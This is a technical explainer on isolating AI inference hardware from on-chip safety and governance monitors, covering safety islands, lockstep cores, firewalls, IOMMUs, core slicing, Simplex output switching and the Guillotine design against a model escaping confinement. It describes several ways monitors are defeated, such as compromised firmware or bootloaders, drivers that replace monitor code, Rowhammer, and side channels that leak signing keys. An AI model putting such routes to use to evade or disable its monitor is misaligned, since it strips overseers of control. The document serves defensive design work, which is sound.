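# Separating AI inference from its safety monitor on one chip

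## Background: AI chips, monitors and independence

An AI chip is an integrated circuit that runs machine-learning models. Designers often pair the model with a monitor, which is hardware or software that checks the circuits running the model and can raise an alarm or act. A monitor that runs on those same circuits may stop when it is needed, such as when they hang, overheat or come under an attacker's control. To address this, designers can give the monitor its own core, memory, clock and power supply on the same piece of silicon. Chip makers already sell such designs to the car industry. In 2025 and 2026, AI governance researchers proposed related designs for data-centre chips, where the monitor would enforce a licence, a usage limit or a treaty.

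### The parts of an AI chip

The CPU's general-purpose cores run the operating system and ordinary programs. They are slow at neural networks, which consist mostly of multiplications and additions on large tables of numbers, so an accelerator does that work. An accelerator is a graphics processor (GPU) or a more specialised engine that performs thousands of these operations at once. The cores and accelerators that run a trained model are called the inference compute. On a car chip, the CPU and accelerators usually sit on one die, a single piece of silicon. In a data centre, the GPU is usually a separate chip, and a host CPU elsewhere in the server sends it work.

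A large model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are far too large to fit on the chip, so they sit in separate memory chips (DRAM), and a memory controller handles every read and write. Caches on the chip keep recently used data close to the cores. An interconnect, often a small packet network, carries traffic between all these blocks. Much of this hardware is shared. *NVIDIA Orin System-on-Chip* (Ditty, 2022) shows that on Orin, an NVIDIA chip for cars and robots, each group of CPU cores has three levels of cache inside it and the groups share a fourth. The CPU and GPU also share one pool of DRAM (HotHardware, *NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin*), so a monitor that keeps its data there has to wait for the model's reads and writes.

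Every digital circuit also needs a clock, a signal that tells it when to take its next step. Typically an oscillator on the circuit board supplies a steady reference, and circuits called phase-locked loops multiply its frequency to the speeds the chip needs. The circuits driven by one clock signal form a clock domain, and a chip has many. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an NVIDIA data-centre GPU and slowed its interconnect, cache and memory clocks one at a time. Cutting the interconnect clock to an eighth of its normal speed reduced prompt-processing performance by 87%. Regulators supply the chip with power, and management logic raises and lowers voltage and frequency with the load. Similarly to a clock domain, a power domain is a group of circuits whose supply the chip can switch or regulate separately.

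A typical NVIDIA chip also contains between 10 and 40 small management cores for jobs such as power management, security and moving data, according to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025). One of them, the GPU System Processor, has full access to everything in the GPU, and the host's driver sends it commands instead of setting the hardware's registers directly. GPUs that have this processor use it by default, and its firmware comes with the driver, according to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*. The chip therefore already has the silicon for a second small computer, which makes an on-chip monitor easy to imagine. But these cores are there to serve the driver, so they are controlled by the same host that a monitor might have to treat as untrusted.

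### Observe, decide, act

Engineers who build safety systems for factories divide a monitor's job among three parts. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) calls them the sensor, which takes measurements; the logic solver, which determines whether action is needed; and the final element, which carries out the action. In its example, the final element is a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar.

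On a chip, the sensor may be a temperature probe, an error signal from a memory, or a counter of operations. The logic may be a few gates or a program on a small core. The action may be an interrupt, a reset, a slower clock or a cut in power. The monitor needs all three to work. Even a monitor with its own core fails if the model's software can overwrite the register that carries its readings, or if the accelerator has jammed the interconnect that its stop command has to cross.

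Existing chips have many sensors, but fewer that can be trusted. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, already measures arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and power. But firmware can access these counters, which were designed for debugging, so Ansari rates them the weakest basis for metering anyone who wants to cheat.

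The three links can be in different places. Ma and Forzani cover only the action, which is slowing the GPU's memory system, and leave detection to others. Detection might happen on the chip, or a trusted authority outside it might send a signed command. In either case, they require the path that carries the trigger to be within the same trusted zone as the circuits it triggers.

### Three things a monitor may guard against

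The oldest concern is random hardware faults, such as a stray particle flipping a bit or a transistor wearing out. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, which restates the car industry's safety standard, describes these failures as unpredictable but following a probability distribution, and notes that engineers can estimate their rates with reasonable accuracy. To guard against such faults, the monitor needs to be physically separated from the circuits it checks, so that no single fault or disturbance disables both.

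Wrong model outputs are a different problem from hardware faults, because they can occur even when every transistor is working. If a vision model misses a pedestrian, a second copy running on other cores misses the same pedestrian, so comparing the two outputs reveals no error. The underlying difficulty is the lack of a specification precise enough to determine which outputs are wrong. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026) attributes the gap to the older standard's assumption that correct software gives the same output for the same input, but this doesn't fully explain it, since a trained network can be perfectly repeatable and still wrong. ISO 8800, a standard from late 2024 for AI in road vehicles, sets requirements for training data, the conditions in which the model may operate, and evidence of how it performs in them. To catch wrong outputs,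 the monitor needs different information or a different method, such as a radar distance check on a camera-based decision. A separate clock helps ensure that this check runs, but doesn't help it detect errors.

The model or the chip's owner may also work against the monitor. Ma and Forzani consider both an AI agent that can run code on the host and rewrite its own low-level GPU programs, and a person who has physical possession of the chip. They assume that neither can alter the chip's circuits, and they give the throttle no interface that software can see. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) consider a harder case, in which the owner may be a state with a laboratory. They put the chip and its monitor inside a tamper-proof enclosure.

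*BARE-AI* (2026), a design for an on-die monitor that protects AI hardware against attackers who flip bits in a model's weights, shows how much that last assumption matters. It lists what would defeat the monitor. An attacker who compromises the trusted firmware can reach the monitor's settings, and a malicious circuit inserted during design or fabrication could bypass any monitor on the die. The guarantees also exclude direct probing of the silicon. A model confined to software has few of these routes, whereas a determined owner may have several, so how much separation is enough depends on which adversary the monitor faces.

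Probability estimates are also less useful against an attacker, who may be able to trigger on demand an event that occurs naturally once in a billion hours. The important questions are then who can write the monitor's firmware, lower its voltage, stop its clock or read its keys.

### Independence and freedom from interference

For faults, as opposed to attacks, the standards have an exact vocabulary. Two failures are independent if the chance of both is the product of their separate chances:

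P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

If each side of a chip has a one in ten thousand chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in that hour is the product, one in a hundred million. Failures are dependent when this multiplication gives the wrong answer. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the car standard, defines two kinds of dependent failure.

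In a cascading failure, one element's failure causes another to fail. In a common-cause failure, two or more elements fail directly from a single event or root cause. Heat can cause either kind. A fault that keeps the accelerator at full power until it overheats the monitor beside it leads to a cascading failure, while a stopped cooling fan that lets both overheat is a common cause. Among common-cause failures, ISO distinguishes common-mode failures, in which the elements fail in the same way. In lockstep, for example, two cores run the same instructions and a circuit compares their outputs at every cycle, so the comparison misses an error only if both cores go wrong in exactly the same way.

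Independence means that no dependent failure, whether cascading or common-cause, can violate a safety requirement. Freedom from interference is weaker and requires only that no cascading failure can do so, according to the 2011 wording of ISO 26262 quoted in *A question about ISO26262* (Haworth, 2017). exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* explains that common-cause failures therefore have no bearing on freedom from interference, and that a cascading failure is permissible if it doesn't harm safety. For example, an accelerator and its monitor may still be free from interference if a crash in the accelerator makes the monitor lose some log entries but the monitor can still stop the car. They may also be free from interference even if one fault can cut power to both.

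The automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) sets how strict the requirements on a car part are, from A (least strict) to D (most strict). Its general industrial counterpart, the safety integrity level (SIL), runs from 1 to 4, and each level requires roughly ten times more risk reduction than the one below. SIL 1 corresponds to reducing risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and SIL 4 by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.

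These levels determine which property a designer has to show. ISO 26262, the car standard, requires freedom from interference when parts with different ASILs share a system. *Jacinto 7 Safety Product Overview* (Yang, 2022) explains this requirement for a family of Texas Instruments chips. When a designer splits one requirement between redundant elements so that each can meet a lower level, the standard requires sufficient independence between them. A data sheet that lists freedom from interference therefore does not show how often both sides fail at once.

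Systematic failures, which people introduce during design, manufacture or maintenance, can create dependence just as random faults can. The definition of *functional independence* (2017) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, also rules out any shared mechanism that works through systematic failure. A physically separate monitor core is therefore not independent if it has the same design bug as the core it monitors.

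### Functional safety and AI compute governance

The first of two traditions behind on-chip monitors is functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. Its general standard is IEC 61508, which ISO 26262 adapts to road vehicles. In the 1970s designers worried mainly about random hardware failures, but as systems became more complex, they had to address systematic failures too. IEC cites a British study of 34 control-system incidents in which 44% of the primary causes lay in the specification, and more than 60% were in place before the system entered service.

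Functional safety methods are already used in commercial chips. The trade publication Semiconductor Engineering describes a driver-assistance chip, with derivatives in production, that contains a safety island, a part of the chip with its own cores, memory, clock and power that supervises the rest. The functional safety standard IEC 61508 is being revised, and voting on the third edition of its hardware part closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). That edition moves the material on semiconductors into a new document. According to exida, the new document runs to more than 100 pages, introduces a new way of analysing redundancy within one chip, and is planned for publication in late 2026 or early 2027. A third edition of ISO 26262 is also at the draft stage. Deliberate attacks remain largely outside the scope of functional safety. Apart from the hazard analysis, the new hardware part of IEC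 61508 sets no requirements of its own against malevolent action and refers readers to separate security standards.

Work on AI compute governance begins by assuming an attacker. It treats chips as the point at which governments or companies can check how people train and use AI, and a monitor that enforces a rule for this purpose is called governance logic. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the main uses as verifiable reports on training and inference, checks on which chips are connected to one another, proof of a chip's location, and licences without which a chip will not run. The most developed proposal is flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), in which a small auditable guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025)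 calls for this processor to have robust access to measurements from the accelerator, a reliable real-time clock and protection against physical attack, most of which are also familiar requirements in safety engineering.

Most of it is still at the proposal stage. Ansari sorted 20 governance mechanisms by readiness and placed on-chip metering of computation among those that still need research and lack working prototypes. Ansari cites an earlier estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years, and that the chips would then need another 4 years to spread widely enough. Legislation on simpler functions may come first. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Senator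 Elizabeth Warren said that under the measures, exported chips would be tagged so that officials can tell which country they are in. Tagging requires much less from the hardware than monitoring a computation and stopping it.

### Degrees of separation

A monitor can stand at five distances from the inference compute. The table gives the usual arrangement at each, though real designs vary.

| Degree | What the monitor has to itself | What it usually still shares |
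|---|---|---|
| Same core | A software partition or a higher privilege level | The core and everything that feeds it |
| Separate core | A processor, often with some private memory | Clock, power, interconnect, main memory |
| Separate clock and power domain | Also its own clock signal, regulated supply and reset | The die, its heat, often the reference oscillator |
| Separate die in one package | Its own silicon, possibly from another manufacturer | The package, its cooling, often the incoming supply |
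| Separate chip | Its own package, and if the designer wishes its own regulator and oscillator | The board, the power input, the link to the AI chip |

Programs can be separated even when they share a core. RISC-V International describes a separation kernel, a minimal layer of software that divides one of NVIDIA's management cores into partitions, so that a program certified to ASIL D can run beside an uncertified one. At the other extreme, NVIDIA lists a car computer for developers with a separate safety microcontroller, made by another company, next to the AI chip.

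The main drawback of placing the monitor farther from the accelerator is that it can observe less. A monitor on the same die can be wired to the accelerator's counters and internal buses. A monitor on another chip can observe only the signals that cross the pins, plus whatever the AI chip reports about itself, which a compromised chip can falsify.

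## Separate cores, memory and buses

A safety island keeps the monitor near the inference compute but gives it enough hardware of its own to work alone. Texas Instruments (TI) builds one into its Jacinto 7 family of car chips. TI's *TDA4VM Processors* describes one chip in the family. The TDA4VM has two Cortex-A72 application cores that run at up to 2 GHz and a deep-learning accelerator that performs up to 8 trillion operations a second. It also has six Cortex-R5F cores, which are small processors for real-time control, and two of them make up the island's processor.

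### Inside the Jacinto 7 island

The island has its own interconnect, peripherals, supply voltage, clock and reset. Each R5F core also has 64 KB of tightly coupled memory, which is fast memory that the core reaches without crossing the main interconnect.

Suppose a driver bug freezes the application cores. The model stops producing output, and software on those cores can no longer report the fault. The island's cores can still fetch instructions from their own memory and use their own peripherals. According to Yang, the island can keep performing safety-critical functions when the rest of the chip, called the main domain, crashes, hangs or needs a reset. But it loses whatever the main domain was supplying, such as processed camera images. So the island's program needs a way to reach a safe state, such as a controlled stop, using only its own inputs and outputs.

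TI designed the whole chip to ASIL D against design errors. For random faults, Yang rates the island at up to ASIL D and the main domain at up to ASIL B. Both ratings assume the customer turns on enough of the hardware diagnostics and adds the recommended software checks. A related chip, the DRA821, extends the island with more R5F cores, raising the processing available at ASIL D from up to 2,000 to up to 4,000 DMIPS (an old measure of integer speed). The island can also use external DRAM at up to ASIL D, for programs that don't fit in on-chip memory.

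### Lockstep

The island's two R5F cores can run in lockstep, as Texas Instruments (2020) explains in its manual for the DRA821. Only the first core, CPU0, uses its memories. A circuit copies each of CPU0's inputs and feeds the copy to CPU1 two clock cycles later. It also delays CPU0's outputs by two cycles so that they line up with CPU1's, then compares the two. Any mismatch raises an interrupt.

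The delay guards against a disturbance that hits both cores at once. If the supply voltage dips at cycle 100, CPU0 is on step 100 of the program while CPU1 is on step 98. The dip will probably corrupt something different in each core, so their outputs will disagree. Without the delay, both cores could make the same mistake on the same step. Texas Instruments gives this reason for the two-cycle delay in another of its processors, and names clock and power failures as the shared causes. In an older safety microcontroller, Texas Instruments (2012) used the same delay and also physically placed each core differently. Antmicro's *Dual-core lockstep in VeeR EL2* (2026) describes an open-source core whose designers can set the delay themselves. A longer delay separates the two cores further in time but also postpones the alarm.

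Lockstep catches both permanent faults, such as a broken transistor, and transient ones, such as a flipped bit. Arm says it detects faults in a few cycles, compared with hundreds or thousands when two discrete processors check each other.

Comparing the two cores' outputs does not catch software errors. If a programmer sets a braking threshold too low, both cores compute the same wrong answer from the same instructions, and their outputs match. The comparison also misses bad sensor readings and design flaws in the core. In TI's arrangement, it misses corrupted words in memory too, because both cores receive the value that CPU0 read. TI protects memory separately with error-correcting codes, extra stored bits that allow the hardware to repair a single wrong bit and detect two.

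The comparator may also fail, and a failed comparator raises no alarm, just like one that has found no errors. *R5F CCM*, part of the documentation for Texas Instruments (TI) diagnostic software, describes a self-test and a command that injects a false error to check that the alarm arrives. The C28x, another TI processor, has two comparators so that one can work while the other is being tested. Its second core starts automatically, but software has to turn on the comparison, and if the developer forgets this step, both cores run without being compared.

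### Requests that cross the border

An island still has to exchange data with the main domain, and a fault can spread through these exchanges. When a core reads a register elsewhere on the chip, it normally waits for the reply. If that part of the chip has crashed, the reply may never come, so a monitor could hang while checking on it.

TI's AM64x and AM243x chips for industrial equipment address this with a timeout gasket, a circuit on the path between the two domains. Texas Instruments' *AM243x and AM64x* (2023) explains that a timer starts when the safety domain sends a request to the main domain. If the timer expires before the request is complete, the gasket cancels the request so that the safety domain doesn't lock up. The gasket also triggers an error event that can interrupt the safety core, according to Texas Instruments' *MTOG*. The safety core can then keep running while it resets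 the main domain. Jacinto 7 also has isolation gaskets.

Software has to set the time limit and start the gasket, and can stop it at any time. If the limit is too short, the gasket cancels requests that a busy main domain would have answered. If the limit is too long, the wait uses up time the monitor needs to respond. A cancelled request leaves the monitor without the value it requested, so its program has to treat a missing answer as a possible fault.

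The AM64x island is much simpler than Jacinto's. Nordic Semiconductor's *AM64x/AM243x features* lists a single Cortex-M4F core, typically at 400 MHz, beside up to two application cores and four R5F cores. The island therefore has no second core to run in lockstep with the first. Texas Instruments (2023) rates versions of the chip at SIL 2 for random faults, which it equates with at most 100 dangerous undetected failures per billion hours. To help a system reach SIL 3, TI adds a second safety processor outside the chip. The two check each other's calculations, and one of them can put the system in a safe state if the results differ.

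A main domain that has gone wrong may also send requests into the island, and firewalls stop these. A firewall is a circuit that checks each request's address and attributes, such as whether it is a read or a write, then passes or blocks it. On the larger Jacinto chips, Texas Instruments (2022) places a firewall directly in front of almost every memory and peripheral. The application cores are one exception, since their firewalls filter outgoing requests.

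These rules only help if the wrong software can't change them. On Jacinto 7, software can't program a firewall directly and must send a message through the system controller interface, according to Texas Instruments. Texas Instruments' *Firewall FAQ* adds that only the system firmware can write to the configuration registers. That firmware may still act on requests from the wrong processor. According to Texas Instruments' *J722S Firewall Descriptions*, for another of its chips, any processor can configure a firewall whose owner is listed as "none". On the AM64x, Texas Instruments (2020) leaves the debug cell outside the region firewalls, and Nordic Semiconductor notes that the two domains can interact by default and that isolation is optional. An integrator who expects an attacker on the main cores therefore has to check each firewall's rules and owner, and trust the system firmware.

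### NVIDIA's larger island

Orin has the same division at a larger scale. Its main part contains 12 application cores and a GPU, and its functional safety island contains eight small Cortex-R52 cores in four lockstep pairs. NVIDIA's *Functional Safety Island (FSI)* lists a dedicated crystal and voltage rail, firewalls, and two controllers for CAN, the network that links a car's control units. Each pair of cores has 512 KB of tightly coupled memory, and the four pairs share another 3 MB, for a total of 5 MB. Ditty reports up to 10,000 DMIPS at ASIL D for the island, about five times the figure for the TDA4VM, and rates the chip as a whole at ASIL B.

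Five megabytes is enough for thresholds, timeouts and plausibility checks, but not for a second copy of a large model. Orin's software can extend the island's code and data into the shared DRAM, according to NVIDIA's *FSI and Safety Services Package (FSISSP) Changes*. The island and the main cores also exchange messages through a reserved part of that DRAM. Anything the island keeps there depends on the main memory system, so a monitor program too large for the island's own memory loses some independence.

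The island also depends on the rest of the chip when it starts. It has no permanent storage, so Orin's bootloader copies its program into memory at every start. Anyone who controls the bootloader can choose what the island runs, unless a signature check prevents it. According to NVIDIA, the island's firmware can also boot before the security keys are installed, but this breaks the security architecture and is only for development.

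Fault reports can be lost even when the island is working correctly. Detectors across Orin send hardware errors to the island, which passes them to a separate microcontroller over a dedicated link and an error pin. NVIDIA's *Safety Framework and Error Reporting* warns that the reporting software for two types of flash storage can hold only one error at a time, so a critical error that occurs while the software is reporting a minor one may be lost. NVIDIA suggests treating every error from this storage as the most critical kind.

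Not every Orin product offers the island. According to a reply in *Function Safety*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, commercial Jetson AGX Orin modules, which go into robots and other machines, don't have the functional safety elements enabled. NVIDIA has kept the design in Orin's successor, Thor. NVIDIA's June 2026 product brief rates Thor at up to SIL 2 for random faults and its island at SIL 3, but the board still has a separate safety microcontroller. A separate chip can also be vulnerable. On the developer kit for IGX Orin, NVIDIA's industrial platform, a board controller running Linux can reset the safety microcontroller and rewrite its firmware, according to NVIDIA's *Software Safety Components*.

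### Carfield and measured interference

A research chip is more useful than these product documents for figures on how much the parts of such a chip disturb each other. *A Reliable, Time-Predictable Heterogeneous SoC for AI-Enhanced Mixed-Criticality Edge Applications* (Garofalo, Ottaviano and colleagues, 2025) presents a 1.2-watt chip whose open-source design is called Carfield. Its secure domain handles trusted start-up and cryptography on hardware separate from the safety functions. The safe domain has private, error-corrected memory and three cores that run in lockstep. A host domain with two larger cores runs general software, and two accelerators handle the heavy computation.

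One accelerator has 12 cores that can work independently or in lockstep, in pairs or triples. Pairs cut its performance by a factor of 1.89 and triples by 2.85. The accelerator can switch between these modes in 82 to 183 clock cycles, so a program can turn on lockstep checking only while it runs an important network. After an error, the hardware can restore a faulty core in as few as 24 cycles.

Garofalo and colleagues measured the worst interference on the host, where a time-critical task that read external memory took 225 times as long when another engine was copying data out of the same memory. Limiting traffic reduced the delay by a factor of 44, but the task was still about five times slower than when it ran alone. Also reserving more than half of a shared cache for the task brought it to 75% of its undisturbed performance. In a second test, the 12-core accelerator ran 12.2 times slower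 while the other accelerator was busy, and recovered fully once each had its own path to memory.

These measurements give an idea of how long a monitor might be delayed if it kept its program or data in shared memory. None of them was taken on the safe domain, whose private memory should protect it from most of this traffic.

| Chip | Main compute | Safety cores | Rating for random faults |
|---|---|---|---|
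| TI TDA4VM (Jacinto 7) | 2 application cores, 4 R5F cores, accelerators | 2 R5F cores, lockstep optional | Island up to ASIL D, main domain up to ASIL B |
| TI AM64x | Up to 2 application cores and 4 R5F cores | 1 M4F core | Chip SIL 2; system up to SIL 3 with a second safety processor |
| NVIDIA Orin | 12 application cores, GPU, other accelerators | 8 R52 cores in 4 lockstep pairs | Island ASIL D, chip ASIL B |
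| Carfield | 2 host cores, 2 accelerators | 3 cores in lockstep | None given (research chip) |

### Why a separate core may not be isolated

The Zynq UltraScale+, a chip from Xilinx, has two R5F cores of the type in Jacinto's island, four application cores and a block of programmable logic. In *The Omnivisor* (2024), Ottaviano, Ciraolo and colleagues had one R5F core run a simple task, repeatedly reading an array, adding up its values and writing the result back. After two seconds, they had another part of the chip start accessing the task's memory. The task crashed when the second R5F core or the programmable logic did this. It survived when the application cores did, because a hypervisor running on those cores, software that keeps several operating systems apart, blocked the access.

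The chip already had hardware that could have prevented the crashes. Its memory protection units work much like TI's firewalls, but they had not been set up for these cores. The Omnivisor extends the hypervisor to program these units whenever it starts a program on a small core. With this protection, the task survived every intrusion, but it still ran up to 142% slower when everything else was competing for memory. Capping the other parts' memory bandwidth as well reduced the slowdown to 7%.

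Ottaviano and colleagues point out that a standard Linux driver gives the system running on the main cores full control over the small ones, including the power to load any code onto them. A monitor can't do much to restrain software that can replace the monitor's own program. The Omnivisor doesn't entirely solve this problem, because it runs on the application cores, and one privileged Linux system can still stop and restart the programs on the small cores. That is reasonable for the Omnivisor's purpose of keeping several control programs from disturbing one another. But if the monitor has to police the main cores, then the monitor itself, or trusted code that runs before the main operating system, needs to set the protections and lock them.

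### Confining the accelerator

An accelerator needs so much data that it usually uses direct memory access (DMA) to fetch it. Software gives a DMA engine an address and a length, and the engine copies the data without further help from the CPU. These requests bypass the CPU's memory checks, so unless something else restricts the engine, it can read or overwrite any memory it can reach, including the monitor's.

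An IOMMU (input-output memory management unit) checks memory requests from devices. Each request carries an identifier for the device that sent it, which the IOMMU uses to find that device's table. It then translates the requested address into a physical one, or rejects the request if the table has no matching entry. A firewall at the memory can check the physical address again. This second check is most useful when different software controls the IOMMU and the firewall, because a single mistake or compromise then doesn't defeat both checks.

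A core may be able to bypass its own memory restrictions by using a DMA engine. Ottaviano and colleagues describe a small core that is not allowed to access another program's memory but can write to the registers of an engine that is, so it can program the engine to fetch the data. The Omnivisor prevents this by restricting access to the engine's registers. It also protects the registers that configure the IOMMU and the memory protection units.

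*A Trust-minimized Platform for Secure AI Accelerator Integration*, by Pauls, Haas and Verma of the Barkhausen Institut in Dresden, goes further and treats the accelerator as untrusted from the start. Chip designers often buy accelerators as finished blocks whose internal logic they can't inspect. The researchers divided a chip into tiles, each with a trusted communication unit that controls all its traffic with the rest of the chip. Tiles can't communicate with each other by default. A small operating system on its own tile opens the channels that each program needs, and the communication units enforce its decisions in hardware. Inside the accelerator's tile, a small RISC-V core passes commands to the accelerator, which can reach only designated parts of the tile's memory.

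In a 22-nanometre layout with 11 tiles, the communication unit occupies 0.10 mm², or 7.7% of the accelerator's tile. This accelerator performs 32 billion operations a second, whereas Orin is rated at up to 275 trillion. A unit of the same size would take up almost none of a chip like Orin, but it would have to handle vastly more traffic, so the area figure is a poor guide to the overhead at that scale. The design can't stop an accelerator from returning wrong answers, so Pauls and colleagues include the accelerators a program uses among the parts it has to trust.

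### Dividing cores or dividing their time

All of these islands give the monitor whole cores. A hypervisor can instead divide the time of shared cores among several virtual machines and run the monitor in one of them. This needs no extra cores, and an operator can add or resize virtual machines later. However, the monitor then stops if the core hangs, and it runs only when the hypervisor schedules it.

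Shared cores also leak information. *Core slicing* (Zhou, Shan and colleagues, 2023) reviews a decade of attacks in which one program learns another's secrets through caches, branch predictors and other parts of a core that both use. An attack called Foreshadow exposed all the memory that Intel's SGX technology was supposed to protect, along with the key a processor uses to prove that it is genuine. Zhou, Shan and colleagues expect more such failures because they think modern cores are too complex for anyone to reason reliably about boundaries inside them. If a monitor signs reports on how a chip is used, a leak of this kind could expose its signing key and let an attacker forge the reports.

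Their alternative, core slicing, places the boundary between cores. A control core manages the machine and assigns the other cores to slices, each with its own cores, memory and devices. To start a slice, the control core resets that slice's cores, which first run a small trusted loader. The loader fills in filter registers that list the memory each core may access and the cores it may interrupt, then locks them. It then hands over the cores, with full privileges, to the slice's own operating system. The filters stay locked until the next reset, which only the control core can order, so even the slice's operating system cannot change them. An IOMMU managed by the control core confines the slice's devices in the same way.

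Zhou and colleagues designed this for cloud customers who don't trust the cloud provider, but it would also suit running a monitor on the control core and the model's software in a slice. The amount of extra hardware looks small. On a very simple RISC-V processor, increasing the number of filter registers from 16 to 32 used 3% more programmable logic, and separate resets for each core used another 1.7%. Zhou and colleagues expect these additions to take up a smaller share of a server processor. Their trusted software is 4,826 lines of code. Speed also favours slices, since two memory-heavy workloads ran 10% and 12% slower in virtual machines than directly on the hardware.

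The prototypes are less complete than the design. The RISC-V board couldn't reset one core at a time, so in the secure version the slices stayed fixed until the whole board restarted. The x86 version, which was used for the comparison with virtual machines, had no security isolation. Under core slicing, operators would also lose the ability to move a customer's running workload to another machine without the customer's involvement. Cloud providers sometimes do this to update the software that manages a machine. Zhou and colleagues expect that updates won't require such moves, because the management software runs on its own core and operators should be able to update it without interrupting customers.

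Some attacks still work between cores. Zhou and colleagues mention attacks that use power consumption, the memory bus or Rowhammer, in which repeated access to one row of DRAM flips bits in neighbouring rows. Rowhammer is especially dangerous for a monitor because an attacker can use it to change the monitor's data as well as to learn it. Address filters don't stop it, since the attacker only accesses memory it is allowed to use. This is another reason to keep the monitor's code and data in private on-chip memory, even if that means a smaller program.

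## How a monitor observes the computation and stops it

A monitor with its own core and private memory still needs a way to observe the model's computation and a way to stop it. If both depend on the accelerator's driver, anyone who takes over the driver also controls the monitor. A separate core is useful only if the monitor can observe and stop the computation without depending on the side it supervises.

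Four kinds of design try to meet this condition. A monitor can replace the model's output with a safer one, halt the core that runs the model, or control the path by which data enters and leaves the accelerator. The fourth kind has no central monitor and instead builds thousands of small locks into the accelerator. Researchers have built and tested output replacement on a real chip, but the other three are mostly designs on paper.

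### Replacing the output

Engineers developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s to try out new control software on dangerous machines. It combines a high-performance controller that they don't fully trust, a simple controller that they understand well, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor only has to check whether the simple controller could still recover if it took over at that moment, not whether the high-performance controller is right.

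In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) gave the untrusted role to a neural network and ran the whole system on one chip. Their journal version, published in 2026 under the same title, reports the same experiments and measurements. The researchers work at Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, and some also work for Accelerat, which makes the hypervisor they used.

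Their chip is a Zynq UltraScale+, the same type that Ottaviano and colleagues used to test the Omnivisor. The hypervisor, CLARE, splits the chip's four application cores into two domains. Linux and the neural network run in the rich domain, which the researchers assume to be untrustworthy. The monitor and the simple controller run in the safe domain, which has its own cores, memory and devices. CLARE also limits how far the two domains compete for cache and memory bandwidth. The setup doesn't use the chip's two small real-time cores, so the monitor relies on CLARE to isolate it from Linux.

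The faster of their two tests uses a Furuta pendulum, a pole that swings freely from the end of a motor-driven arm. The controller has to keep the pole upright. Every 4 milliseconds, the safe domain measures the angles of the arm and the pole, calculates how fast each is moving, and sends these four numbers to the rich domain. The network returns a motor command. The safe domain also calculates a command with the simple controller, and the monitor selects which of the two reaches the motor. Linux has no direct access to the sensors or the motor. If an attacker takes over Linux, the network's commands may become useless or malicious, but the monitor still gets true measurements and still controls the motor.

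The monitor decides with a single number, the instability index:

xᵀPx

Here x lists the two angles and two speeds, measured relative to perfect balance, and P is a fixed table of 16 numbers. The states with an index below 1 form an ellipsoid. The researchers chose P to make this ellipsoid as large as possible while keeping it inside the region from which the simple controller can restore balance. When the index reaches 1, the monitor switches to the simple controller. It returns control to the network only when the index falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching. The monitor also checks that the network's reply is fresh, so it can switch when Linux hangs or runs late.

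The monitor needs very little computing. In 10,000 samples, calculating the index took at most 0.4 microseconds and the switching logic at most 3.1. The round trip to the network, including the network's calculation, took between 289 and 3,976 microseconds, so the slowest reply arrived only 24 microseconds before the end of the 4-millisecond period. On a longer run a reply might well miss the deadline, but the monitor has a fallback for that. When the researchers pushed the pole, the network drove it towards instability, and the monitor switched to the simple controller, which brought the pole back.

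The monitor tests the pole's current state, not the state the next command will put it in, so a bad enough command could push the pole beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a strict guarantee requires predicting one step ahead. They left this prediction out because time was tight and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also tested points on the ellipsoid's boundary while varying the parameters of their pendulum model by 5%. They found no point from which the simple controller would fail, though they note that sampling can't prove there is none.

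The other test uses a wheeled rover in a 20-metre corridor. An equation that covers every obstacle is hard to write, so the monitor uses distances. The safe domain receives up to 300,000 points from each scan of a lidar, a laser rangefinder, and reduces them to three distances, measured straight ahead and 45 degrees to each side. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the safe domain limits its speed to 1.5 metres a second, then to 1, and then stops it until a person acknowledges the stop. The camera connects only to the rich domain because the researchers consider lidar more reliable for measuring distance.

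The researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, and the safe domain ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond scan. They then doubled the network's speed commands, as an attacker in the rich domain might. The safe domain capped the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course. This attack was mild because it didn't include an attempt to break through the hypervisor. It also showed that the monitor's side warning zones depended on the rich domain behaving normally. The researchers had kept those zones small partly because the network's last layer can't request more than 1 metre a second, a limit the simulated attack removed.

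The journal version reports no false alarms and no missed obstacles in the rover experiments. It notes that a faulty or spoofed lidar could still hide an obstacle, and recommends a separate check on the sensor. The rover's safe domain needed two of the four cores and ran a stripped-down Linux, which is still a lot of software to trust.

Both networks were tiny, with 769 parameters for the pendulum and two hidden layers of 100 neurons for the rover, and both ran on CPU cores. Nesti and colleagues leave accelerators to future work. A larger network would not necessarily need a larger monitor, because the monitor checks the state of the pendulum or rover, not the network. But this approach works only if the monitor can measure the danger without relying on the network and has a simple action that is known to be safe. A robot often meets both conditions. For a model that writes computer code,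 refusing to answer may serve as the safe action, but nobody has a formula like xᵀPx for telling when to use it.

### Halting the core

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) treats the model itself as the attacker. Its design aims to prevent a model from studying the software that confines it, finding a flaw and escaping. An ordinary hypervisor shares cores with its guests, so it could leak information to the model. Guillotine therefore runs only the model's code on model cores and only the monitor on hypervisor cores. The hypervisor cores have their own caches and DRAM, which no bus connects to the model cores.

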